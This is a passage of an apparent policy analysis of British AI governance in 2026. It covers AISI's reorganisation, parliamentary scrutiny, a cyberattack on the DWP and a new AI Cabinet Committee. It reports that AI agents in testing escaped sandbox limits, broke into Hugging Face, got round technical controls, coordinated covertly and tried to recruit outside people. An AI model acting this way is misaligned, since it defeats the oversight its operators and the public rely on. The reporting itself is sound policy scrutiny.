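In November, however, Andrew Western, a work and pensions minister, returned to the July wording. He told Catherine Fookes, an MP, that the AI Taskforce existed to drive the overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth". She had asked about entry-level jobs, and his officials may have reused an old sentence. Still, the government does not seem to have formally changed the remit, so it is hard to say how much of the unit's time goes to safety.

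### Where AISI sits now

AISI belonged to DSIT until July 2026, and its web pages still name DSIT as its department. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office according to the fact sheet, and to the OPMC according to the press release on the AI Taskforce. Both probably describe the same move, because the OPMC contains the core of the Cabinet Office.

Official announcements since then are consistent with this. The Cabinet Office issued Narayan's October statement, which described AISI's testing of new models. On the same day, the department and AISI jointly published a press release with other bodies, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). AISI therefore almost certainly answers to Cabinet Office ministers, even if some of the administrative transfer is unfinished.

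It is less certain whether AISI is part of the AI Taskforce or sits alongside it. The July announcement treated them separately, and it is unclear whether Ilott kept the oversight of AISI he had at DSIT. AISI is a substantial organisation, with more than 100 technical specialists. Either way, its warnings now pass through one fewer department before reaching the Prime Minister.

### Objections in the House of Lords

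Peers challenged the changes on the day of Smith's statement. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked a private notice question, the Lords' procedure for urgent matters. According to Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026), he wanted to know what abolishing DSIT would mean for AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund, the Government Digital Service and UK Research and Innovation. Baroness Anderson answered for the Cabinet Office.

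The main complaint was delay. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer and professor of engineering, thought a reorganisation like this would take a year, which he called "an eternity in AI", equal to three generations of frontier models. He asked Anderson to assure the House that AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit would keep up their momentum. Another peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time".

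Anderson agreed that technology was moving faster than ever and said this was why the government would have a dedicated minister attending Cabinet. She argued that science and technology should not be "an isolated issue", and that spreading them across departments would make government more coherent and agile. This was a reasonable defence of the new structure, but Tarassenko had asked about the transition. Press reports of Anderson's answers include no timetable for it.

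She was more specific about money, saying that UK Research and Innovation would keep its £9.22 billion budget for research and development. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, then said that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year, and put Britain's spending at roughly 0.3% of that, or about £1.5 billion. He asked whether the government would specialise in areas where Britain was strong or keep trying to lead in every area. Anderson replied that technology-driven growth was a priority, but did not say which the government would do.

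Before Burnham took office, the trade body techUK and the Startup Coalition had made similar objections, writing to him that breaking up DSIT would be "the wrong change at the wrong time", according to Government Technology. They valued having a "single front door" to government. Johnson, the former DSIT adviser, predicted that science and AI would lose out in a business department also responsible for workers' rights and steel. Reynolds told the BBC that science would be "at the forefront" of his department, and that joining research to business would help commercialise British inventions. Johnson's worry applies more to research funding and the Sovereign AI Unit than to AI strategy, which went to the Cabinet Office.

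The reorganisation caused some confusion at first. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams would end up. But the AI Taskforce had a director general within another week, and in October Narayan told Parliament that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's testing, at least, does not seem to have stopped for the year that Tarassenko feared. The AI Taskforce has published too little for anyone outside government to judge whether the reorganisation slowed it down.

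## September to 29 November 2026: the warnings and events before the announcement

While the government was still settling DSIT's teams into their new departments, MPs began to ask Narayan about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks largely by themselves. On 4 September Chi Onwurah wrote to him on behalf of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about an incident in July, when several of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

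Onwurah asked which reporting rules covered such incidents and whether Narayan thought they were adequate. She also asked how confident he was in the companies' testing before release, and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering legal requirements. The rest of her letter was about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister and the chair of ARIA, a public body that funds cutting-edge research. He had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to stay on at ARIA, which Onwurah called "a clear conflict of interest".

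### Narayan's statement on AI agents

Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that there had been several such cases over the summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. In each case, people gave an agent a task, usually with some rules, and left it to work for hours or days. Some agents got round technical controls or reached real-world systems their operators had not meant them to reach. Others set up channels to coordinate with each other, or tried to get people outside the test to act for them.

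Narayan asked MPs to see the incidents in context. All arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some test environments contained configuration errors, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. He wrote that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

Later in the same statement he wrote that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. It isn't clear whether he meant the organisations running the agents or the ones the agents broke into. If he meant the first group, a company could meet the standards and still lose control of its agents, which suggests the standards are too low. Narayan promised to look with the Security Minister at strengthening them, either through a forthcoming statutory code of practice or guidance from the National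 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

Narayan also gave Parliament a figure from tests AISI had published in May. Every five months since late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models could be relied on to finish had become twice as long. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. At that rate, if a model could complete one-hour tasks, its successor a year later could complete tasks of just over five hours. The most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend, so progress was probably already faster than this when Narayan gave the figure.

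The new money in the statement was £115 million from the government's Defence Investment Plan for two programmes. One was on the biological risks of AI, and the other would build a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also listed general cyber security measures, including £210 million for public services and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. The NCSC was working with industry on a national defence system called Cyber Shield. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers to manage their cyber risks better.

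Most of this would help potential victims defend themselves. Narayan proposed no new duties for the companies whose agents had escaped and did not say whether voluntary commitments were still enough. After its own incident, AISI had stopped the relevant work, investigated, and published the results. It was now restricting its agents' internet access and monitoring its tests in real time.

### Regulation in September and October

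Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (BIST Committee), the select committee that scrutinises DBIST. He wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation, and evidently asked about a letter that Narayan had supposedly sent to the rest of the Cabinet. A week later Narayan (2026) replied that he was "happy to confirm" he had not sent his colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week. He had instead published an article in the Times, and enclosed a copy.

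Byrne had good reason to ask, because a minister starts a write-round, which seeks the government's collective agreement to a proposal, by sending a letter to Cabinet colleagues. Narayan's answer suggests that he had not yet sought that agreement for a proposal to regulate, although his denial covered only one particular week. On policy, he neither offered a law nor ruled one out, but promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

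The pressure on him grew over the following weeks, some of it from people who had worked for the AI companies. When asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, Narayan said the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills and factories, but that these achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors. His point was that laws need expert institutions to enforce them. Britain in 2026 had roughly the opposite problem with frontier AI, since AISI had the experts but no law to enforce. However,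 Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

The Cabinet Office published a set of measures the same day. Frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems in two pilot projects, and ministers wanted to extend the work. They would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services against AI systems that evade human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Onwurah had raised a similar subject five weeks earlier. Officials had started planning for a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

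Apart from the extra use of AI in cyber defence, these were mostly promises to examine something. Narayan also told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though he had no general power to stop them from doing so.

### The BIST Committee's inquiry

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee held its first hearing on AI safety the next day, 13 October. The MPs heard three panels in one afternoon, according to the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first panel consisted of researchers and former laboratory staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next, and the MPs put the first panel's evidence to them.

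The last panel included Henry de Zoete, a director of AISI; Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, who runs science and innovation at DBIST. No minister appeared. Before July, officials from DSIT alone could have covered most of the same topics.

Afterwards Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules and said senior officials had admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". Both remarks are in the press notice that launched the inquiry, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The measures of 12 October support his account of what officials said, since the Cabinet Office had left their details to later talks with parliamentarians and technical experts, although a committee chair has every reason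 to put an official's answer as sharply as possible.

The inquiry has no end date. The BIST Committee plans to publish short reports as it goes, return to questions that ministers leave unanswered, and track ministers' promises.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. *Guardrails for growth* presents safety rules as a condition of prosperity. The MPs cited estimates from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. They put the top of that range at up to £38 billion of extra output each year. They argued that Britain would get these benefits only if people and businesses trusted AI, and that the summer's incidents had damaged that trust. This was a shrewd way to address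 a government that had put growth at the centre of its AI policy, though lack of trust is surely not the only thing that keeps firms and hospitals from using AI.

The MPs found that frontier AI was advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks, and that Britain had no legislative framework for it. They identified ten gaps and made recommendations on each. The first gap was that nobody had defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable. Without that definition, a regulator would not know when to step in.

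Five of the gaps concern what the government can find out. It has no legal right to examine a model before release, and developers don't have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. No independent body has to verify their safety claims. Developers don't have to report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

To close three more gaps, the MPs wanted stronger controls on how companies train, contain and internally use a model before releasing it, a power for the state to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and better safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The tenth gap is that people harmed by AI lack adequate ways to get redress.

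AISI cannot fill these gaps, because it is not a regulator and depends on the companies' cooperation. The MPs valued its work highly but pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee early access to models. Cooperation also does not settle what happens when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

The MPs concluded that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. They also said AI safety depends on the government's ability to assemble people with the right skills. They called for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together, because they thought no single remedy would be enough. Their remedies included targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

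Several departments would have to help write such a strategy, so it would probably need collective agreement.

Labour MPs hold seven of the 11 seats on the committee that produced the report, so Burnham could not easily dismiss it as an opposition attack. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. It asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety.

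### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 3 November Narayan called a serious cyber breach "extremely likely" and said that public bodies and companies were not ready for one (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*). Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also warned that month that he expected Britain to face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, as criminals and states such as Russia and China made more use of the technology.

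The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays pensions and benefits to millions of people and spends more than any other department. On the night of Thursday 26 November it detected an intrusion and began taking services offline as a precaution, though some accounts date the attack to Friday 27 November. *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reported that the DWP confirmed on Saturday that the incident was deliberate. The department described it as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems. The Prime Minister's Office had said on Friday there was no evidence of a malicious attack on other departments.

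Payments continued as normal, but people could not make a new claim online or update an existing one. These services were still unavailable on Sunday, when Lucy Powell, the education secretary, told Sky News that attacks on government departments could become "potentially more frequent", according to The News International's *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks amid DWP hack* (2026).

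Some of the affected systems held personal data, but the DWP found no evidence that the attackers had taken any, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). Burnham told MPs on Monday that shutting down the services might look like a failure but was part of a "well-rehearsed plan" to protect people's information.

He also blamed AI, and did so more firmly as his answer went on. According to the transcript of his hearing, the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he first said that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". About a minute later he told the MPs that the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack.

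His own office was more cautious that day, saying only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Nobody in government has said publicly whether AI helped human hackers or an AI agent carried out the attack by itself, and ministers have not named a suspect.

Speed is fairly weak evidence, because hackers have used automated tools for decades. The NCSC may well have better evidence that it can't publish while the investigation continues. For now, the public has to take the claim largely on trust. Burnham made the claim before the investigation he had ordered could have reached any conclusions.

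That investigation, which Burnham called urgent, will look into the cause of the attack. He also asked for two reviews. The DWP will run the first, led by experts, to make its services more resilient and identify lessons for other departments. He asked Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, to commission the second, a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He gave MPs no deadline for the investigation or the reviews when he announced them.

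Burnham supported his warning by telling the MPs that public and private sector organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

The reported increase is large, but Burnham gave no totals, so the number of reports may still be small. He was also counting reports rather than attacks, and after a month of official warnings, organisations may have become more willing to report an attack or more likely to assume that AI had played a part in it. It would help to know how the NCSC decides that an attack was AI-assisted.

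The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks shortly before the one on the DWP, which makes Burnham's comparison more plausible. But it stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses rather than new ones. Horne had made a similar point, predicting that AI would let attackers find and exploit, on a huge scale, vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". If they are right, much of the remedy is ordinary maintenance, such as replacing old software and installing updates quickly, and each department can do a lot of that without a new AI policy.

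### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

Burnham's office said he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, on Saturday 28 November. It said he would speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

On Sunday AISI's two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and the press quoted a third.

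Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether it would end in recursive self-improvement.

The directors also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They expressed less uncertainty about this than about their forecast, and it is the kind of judgement that AISI is best placed to make.

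They concluded from these two points that "on the current course" AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, with potentially serious harm, but they remained "highly uncertain". The argument depends on both points, because faster development would be less worrying if safety techniques improved at the same pace, and weak techniques would matter less if there were plenty of time to improve them. It does not depend on full recursive self-improvement, because AI that merely helps human engineers work much faster could open the same gap.

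Some reports made the letter sound more definite than it was. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times attributed to AISI the view that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Liaison Committee's transcript shows that Burnham said this in his own words, after he had finished reading the first passage. De Zoete and Burnikell had just called that prospect highly uncertain.

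Even so, the official position had changed since September. Narayan's statement had treated the problem as hypothetical, warning that the risk to the public could be significant if capabilities outran the techniques for controlling them. Less than three months later, the government's own specialists believed that the current course could lead to that situation. AISI's judgement deserves weight because its staff can test some models before release, although outsiders can't check any unpublished evidence behind it.

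The letter probably did not surprise Burnham. He had said in September that AI would top Britain's G20 agenda, and he told the Liaison Committee that preparations for the presidency had already brought him "lots of comment from various quarters" pointing to a change in the government's posture. He had also taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The directors dated their letter Sunday, the day before his hearing, and Downing Street published the AI Security Institute (2026) letter at 3.24pm on Monday, ten minutes after its own news story. Officials seem to have prepared the letter for publication, though that would not make it less sincere.

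At the hearing Byrne asked Burnham how he would upgrade the country's defences against AI-enabled attacks, and what he would do about AI systems advancing "faster than our ability to keep them safe". Burnham answered both questions together, moving between AISI's letter and the attack on the DWP, before setting out four principles for the G20. But the attack and the letter call for rather different policies. Better defences would make departments harder to hack, but would do little to slow down a company using AI to build more powerful AI. And a law on how companies develop frontier models might not stop a criminal who has already downloaded an older one.

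## The announcement of 30 November 2026, the letter, and the remit and members

Burnham's answer to Byrne contained four principles for keeping AI safe but did not mention the AI Cabinet Committee. His office mentioned the committee in one sentence of a news story that afternoon, and press reports have relied on that sentence since.

### The hearing

This was Burnham's first appearance before the Liaison Committee as Prime Minister. Dame Meg Hillier chaired the session, and 14 other select committee chairs attended, including Byrne and Onwurah. Hillier began with the attack on the DWP. According to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, Burnham ended his reply by saying he had "something significant to say about AI" and asking whether to say it then or later. Hillier first asked for his advice for benefit claimants, then called Byrne, whose question gave Burnham the chance to make his statement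 on AI.

Burnham asked the MPs to treat the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". He said he did not want to alarm anyone, and that within a decade AI would bring large gains in areas such as health research and productivity. But he said all the advice he had received was that countries would have to make the decisive choices about AI during Britain's G20 presidency. He added that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom, and credited Rishi Sunak with creating AISI, which he called "a global asset".

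The answer was entirely about what countries should agree with each other. Burnham may have left the Cabinet committee out of it because the committee only decides what British ministers will do. His office says he did announce the committee at the hearing, which covered 71 questions.

### The news story

The Prime Minister's Office published its story at 3.14pm. The headline and three summary points covered human control of AI, the G20 and Burnham's talks with AI companies. The AI Cabinet Committee appeared further down, after a sentence on how fast frontier AI was advancing. Burnham would chair it, and its purpose was "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The story also included a three-paragraph statement from Burnham, which did not mention the committee.

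British and American journalists focused mostly on Burnham's warnings about AI rather than on the new AI Cabinet Committee. Self (2026) gave the committee one short sentence in *Burnham*, a long report, and ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) led with the danger of AI outpacing human control. Woollacott (2026) stressed the need for an urgent international agreement in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Zhang (2026), writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, however, put the committee in both the headline and the first sentence of *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会* ("British Prime Minister announces AI Cabinet Committee").

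Much of the news story was about cyber security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that don't comply. The bill would not necessarily cover the Department for Work and Pensions, because the government promised only an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should apply to government services.

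The bill would therefore give a hospital a legal deadline for reporting an attack by an AI agent, while Burnham was proposing that countries agree on quick reporting by the company that built the agent.

The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The office did not break down the total, so AISI's share is unclear, and it did not say whether the AI Cabinet Committee would have any say over the money.

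AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami and to help AI companies have their models independently evaluated. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. One of the summary points was a request for the companies to work with AISI on the new standards. This is probably sensible, since developers know their own systems best, but it also gives them a chance to argue for standards they already meet.

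### The letter to the Liaison Committee

At 7.49pm the Prime Minister's Office published a two-page letter on AI from Burnham to the Liaison Committee. It is easy to confuse with the four-page letter from AISI to Burnham, which the same office had released that afternoon.

Burnham's letter came out unusually quickly, on the evening of his hearing, and to judge by its title dealt with AI alone. Starmer gave evidence to the Liaison Committee on 23 March 2026 and sent his follow-up letter three weeks later, on 13 April, as the Committee's *Letter from the Prime Minister relating to his appearance before the Committee* (2026) shows. Officials may well have drafted Burnham's letter in advance, as they seem to have done with the news story.

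The afternoon's statement came too late for most of the day's coverage. Self, ABC News and The Straits Times had already published their reports, but Zhang cited it in an article that appeared overnight. The press does not appear to have quoted the letter.

### The four principles

Burnham called his four points "principles" when he spoke to MPs, while his office called them "guardrails". The two versions also differ in substance in a few places.

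| Principle | What Burnham told MPs | What his office published |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene, with control "at every level" | The same, without "at every level" |
| Transparency | Governments and the public know the risks; developers disclose what they know and report incidents rapidly | The same in substance |
| Independent verification | Independent experts can check how well developers manage the risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs" | Independent experts can check, with no mention of embedding them |
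| AI for good | Maximise the benefits while closing down the risks, and concentrate models in the hands of good actors | AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors |

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the control that Burnham asked for, and AISI had just warned him about the limits of current safety techniques. A developer who took the warning and the principle literally might have to stop at some level of capability until those techniques improved. The news story does not mention a pause or any limit on development.

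It is also unclear who should be able to intervene. A developer's engineers can usually shut down a model that runs on the company's own computers, but the British government has no general power to make them do so. The BIST Committee had asked for such a power less than two weeks earlier.

Transparency was the most familiar of the four, because Onwurah had asked about incident reporting in September and the BIST Committee had since recommended it. Burnham went further by asking developers to be open about "what they know". This could include how much of their research is now done by AI, which is AISI's biggest worry. He did not say how much developers would have to publish and how much they could tell governments in confidence.

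Byrne straight away told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have decent reasons for redacting such material, for example if it would help attackers or competitors, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is justified or just convenient for the company. Somebody independent would have to check the full version, so transparency probably depends on verification.

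Embedding experts inside the companies is potentially the most important idea in Burnham's answer. Outside evaluators usually test a model around the time of its release, but recursive self-improvement would happen earlier, inside the company, perhaps with models the public never sees. An expert working there would have a much better chance of noticing it.

One objection is that companies guard their research closely, and another is that inspectors who work beside the same engineers every day may come to share their outlook. Burnham said only "potentially", and the news story does not mention the idea, so the government had probably not settled on it.

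Burnham's fourth principle is more of an aim than a rule. He wanted developers to concentrate on getting their models to good actors and keeping them from bad ones. In practice, this is hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights, since the company can't choose who downloads them. The published version, about keeping AI out of the wrong hands, is a little easier to reconcile with a general release that has good safeguards. Neither version mentions published weights, and the government might not want a dispute over them, because many British firms and researchers rely on models released this way.

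Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed much of the BIST Committee's report. The two overlap on incident reporting and independent checks, but the MPs had wanted legal duties for developers in Britain, while Burnham presented his principles as the start of an international conversation. The principles also do not cover protection for whistleblowers or compensation for people harmed by AI, two of the gaps the MPs' report identified.

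Burnham's principles are separate from the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible AI development that appeared the same week. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten commitments after King Charles invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. Burnham was almost certainly referring to them when he told the MPs that the King had been bringing people together on AI and that there would be a session at the palace later, following up work at Ditchley Park.

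LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the signatories. Signing does not commit the companies to Burnham's four principles, which he addressed mainly to governments.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on the four principles, during Britain's presidency in 2027. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from. A G20 agreement would reach companies that are hard to regulate through British law.

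The Prime Minister's Office did not say what legal form the compact would take. G20 declarations are political promises and do not legally bind countries. The BIST Committee had asked how Britain could secure a global convention, which suggests a treaty. A compact could be much weaker than a treaty, but it would be quicker to agree, and Burnham's argument was largely about urgency. The story does not explain the compact's name, though Burnham used to be mayor of Greater Manchester.

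The plan seems to have become definite quickly, at least in public. On 19 November Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked which aspects of AI security Britain would prioritise at the G20, and whether they would include the security of AI models, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the resilience of critical infrastructure. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, answered on 27 November that the government wanted more cooperation on the opportunities and risks of AI, and would share the full details of its priorities after the Miami summit.

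Three days later Burnham had four principles and a name for the agreement. Elmore may have been leaving the news to the Prime Minister, as ministers often do before a big announcement, or the weekend's calls and AISI's letter may have brought the plan forward. The first explanation is a little more likely, because Burnham told MPs that preparations for the G20 had been going on for some time.

The published material does not connect the Manchester Compact to the AI Cabinet Committee. Some group of ministers will have to agree what Britain is asking other countries to sign, particularly if the compact would oblige Britain to change its own laws. The AI Cabinet Committee would be a natural place to make that decision, but so would the National Security Council, whose published remit in May 2026 included foreign policy and "global issues".

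### The calls to Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to his office, Burnham pressed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in his calls on Saturday 28 November about what they were seeing in their research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. The office published his questions but not their replies.

Burnham gave MPs some idea of the companies' replies when Byrne asked whether they would go along with the principles. He said he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic. He had gathered from some people in the industry that "intervention is needed" and that even they were becoming worried that AI was accelerating without guardrails. He said his intervention had come from these conversations, from AISI and from talks with other leaders.

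It made sense to ask, because Amodei and Hassabis can see research that no government sees, and a company that says its own industry needs restraining is speaking partly against its interests. However, rules can also suit companies that are already ahead and can afford to comply. "Intervention" might mean anything from a reporting duty to limits on what competitors may release, and a company that wants governments to act may not agree to let inspectors into its own offices.

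Burnham's two main sources, AISI and the companies, are not entirely independent. AISI relies on the companies for access to their models, and some of what its directors know about AI-assisted research must come from the people doing it. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached its view separately.

Burnham announced the principles before this round of calls had reached Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The news story mentioned no call to any Chinese developer or to Meta, which had given evidence to the BIST Committee in October alongside the other three companies.

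### The remit

The government stated the AI Cabinet Committee's purpose in one sentence of the news story, but does not appear to have published terms of reference.

In the Cabinet Office list of May 2026, nearly every committee's terms of reference begin with the words "To consider", followed by a subject. Departments can tell from terms like these which papers to send where. The Home Office cannot tell from a promise to unlock the opportunities of AI whether its plans for police use of AI should go to the AI Cabinet Committee or somewhere else.

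The exception in the May list was the National Security Council's resilience sub-committee, whose job was to "oversee implementation and delivery". The AI Cabinet Committee could get a similar role. It would then check what departments had done as well as decide what they should do, which would bring its work close to that of the AI Taskforce.

The wording puts opportunity first, which is odd because the rest of the news story is mostly about danger. It resembles how ministers had already described the AI Taskforce, whose launch announcement promised to "unlock growth and prosperity", so an official may have reused a familiar phrase. Zhang translated the second half into Chinese as managing the risks that come with AI, which is probably what "managing it safely" was meant to say.

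The order of the clauses in a press officer's sentence is weak evidence that growth will win whenever the two aims conflict. Elmore's answer to Collins had linked them differently, describing action on the most critical risks as a way to "drive adoption and enable growth". If ministers believe that, they may not see much conflict. The choice is harder when a safety measure would delay a profitable product or put off an investor, and the published sentence doesn't indicate how the AI Cabinet Committee should decide such a case.

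The news story does not say whether the AI Cabinet Committee will oversee AISI, agree the policy for any law on frontier AI, or deal with AI's effects on jobs. It is also unclear whether the committee will cover military uses of AI, since the National Security Council normally handles defence.

### The chair

Burnham will chair the AI Cabinet Committee himself. This is the firmest fact about the new body.

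Burnham's office did not name a deputy chair. Five of the seven committees that Starmer chaired or co-chaired in May 2026 had one, usually his chief secretary but the Chancellor on the Middle East committee. Burnham will need a deputy more than most prime ministers do, because he will be hosting the G20 for a year. Without one, the AI Cabinet Committee may have to wait until he is free to meet, or do more of its business by letter.

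Louise Haigh seems the most likely choice, since her department is responsible for AI strategy and AISI. Narayan knows the subject better, but a minister of state wouldn't usually chair a meeting of secretaries of state.

### The members

The news story names no member except Burnham, and later press reports add no others. The government does not appear to have published an updated list of Cabinet committees since the announcement.

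In May 2026 the Chancellor sat on ten of the twelve committees and sub-committees, and on six of the seven that Starmer chaired or co-chaired. John Healey, the present Chancellor, is therefore likely to sit on the AI committee. Haigh is also a likely member, as is Jonathan Reynolds, who is responsible for the science budget and the Sovereign AI Unit.

Narayan does not need to be a full member of the Cabinet to join, as the Institute for Government notes that some more junior ministers sit on Cabinet committees. Leaving out the Minister for Artificial Intelligence would be strange, though he could still argue his case in meetings as an invited guest. The institute also warns that membership may reflect a minister's relationship with the prime minister as much as their policy area, so predictions based on job titles can easily be wrong.

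The membership of the home, foreign and defence secretaries is harder to predict, and would be a better indication of the AI Cabinet Committee's purpose. If the committee is mainly meant to get hospitals and schools to use AI, Burnham could leave all three out and choose the health and education secretaries. If it is meant to prepare for AI-enabled attacks or a loss of control over AI, he would probably want all three included from the start. The Manchester Compact is another reason to include the foreign secretary, whose department is already answering MPs' questions about AI and the G20.

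Burnham also has to decide how large the committee should be. The committees that Starmer chaired or co-chaired in May 2026 had between three and 12 members. AI affects almost every department, so there is a case for including nearly any minister, but including them all would create almost a second Cabinet. A smaller committee could invite other ministers when needed, as the official list allows.

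It isn't clear whether experts will attend. Vallance stopped being a minister in July, and AISI's directors have never been ministers, so none of them would normally be members. In the Cabinet Office list, only the entry for COBR, the committee that handles national emergencies, expressly provides for inviting officials and outside representatives. Other committees can hear from officials, but Lord O'Donnell complained to the House of Lords that they did not do so routinely enough. If only ministers were present, a discussion of recursive self-improvement would depend heavily on how well they had been briefed.

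### The secretariat

The news story does not mention a secretariat. The Cabinet Secretariat serves Cabinet committees by default, so it will probably arrange the meetings and write the minutes.

The committee also needs people to prepare the substance of its discussions, and the Cabinet Secretariat's staff are mostly generalists. Johnson gave his science council a dedicated office to do this. The AI Taskforce looks like the nearest equivalent today, because it already works at the centre of government and its chair, Vallance, ran that office.

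One drawback of having the AI Taskforce write the papers is that it has its own programme to deliver, and ministers would judge its progress largely from its own account. It would also have to present the risks of AI fairly while being responsible for getting public bodies to use more AI. AISI could supply the technical evidence on risk, but it has no experience of running a Cabinet committee and now has international standards to write.

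### How often it will meet

The government has not announced how often the AI Cabinet Committee will meet. Cabinet committees do not have to meet at fixed intervals, and Johnson's science council rarely met. The public may never find out how often the AI committee meets.

AISI's letter contains a good argument for frequent meetings. de Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI "may only become available once it is already under way". A committee that met every three months could miss the whole period in which its decisions would have made a difference. Burnham could call ministers together at short notice, as happens with COBR, but they would need to have discussed in advance what evidence should trigger a meeting and how they would respond.

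Very frequent meetings also have a drawback. Ministers have limited time, and they would soon send junior ministers in their place to a weekly meeting with little to decide.

### The start date

No start date has been published. The Prime Minister's Office wrote that Burnham had announced the "creation" of the AI Cabinet Committee, but also that he "will chair" it, so on 30 November it may have been decided on and not yet set up. It could first meet as soon as he has chosen the members.

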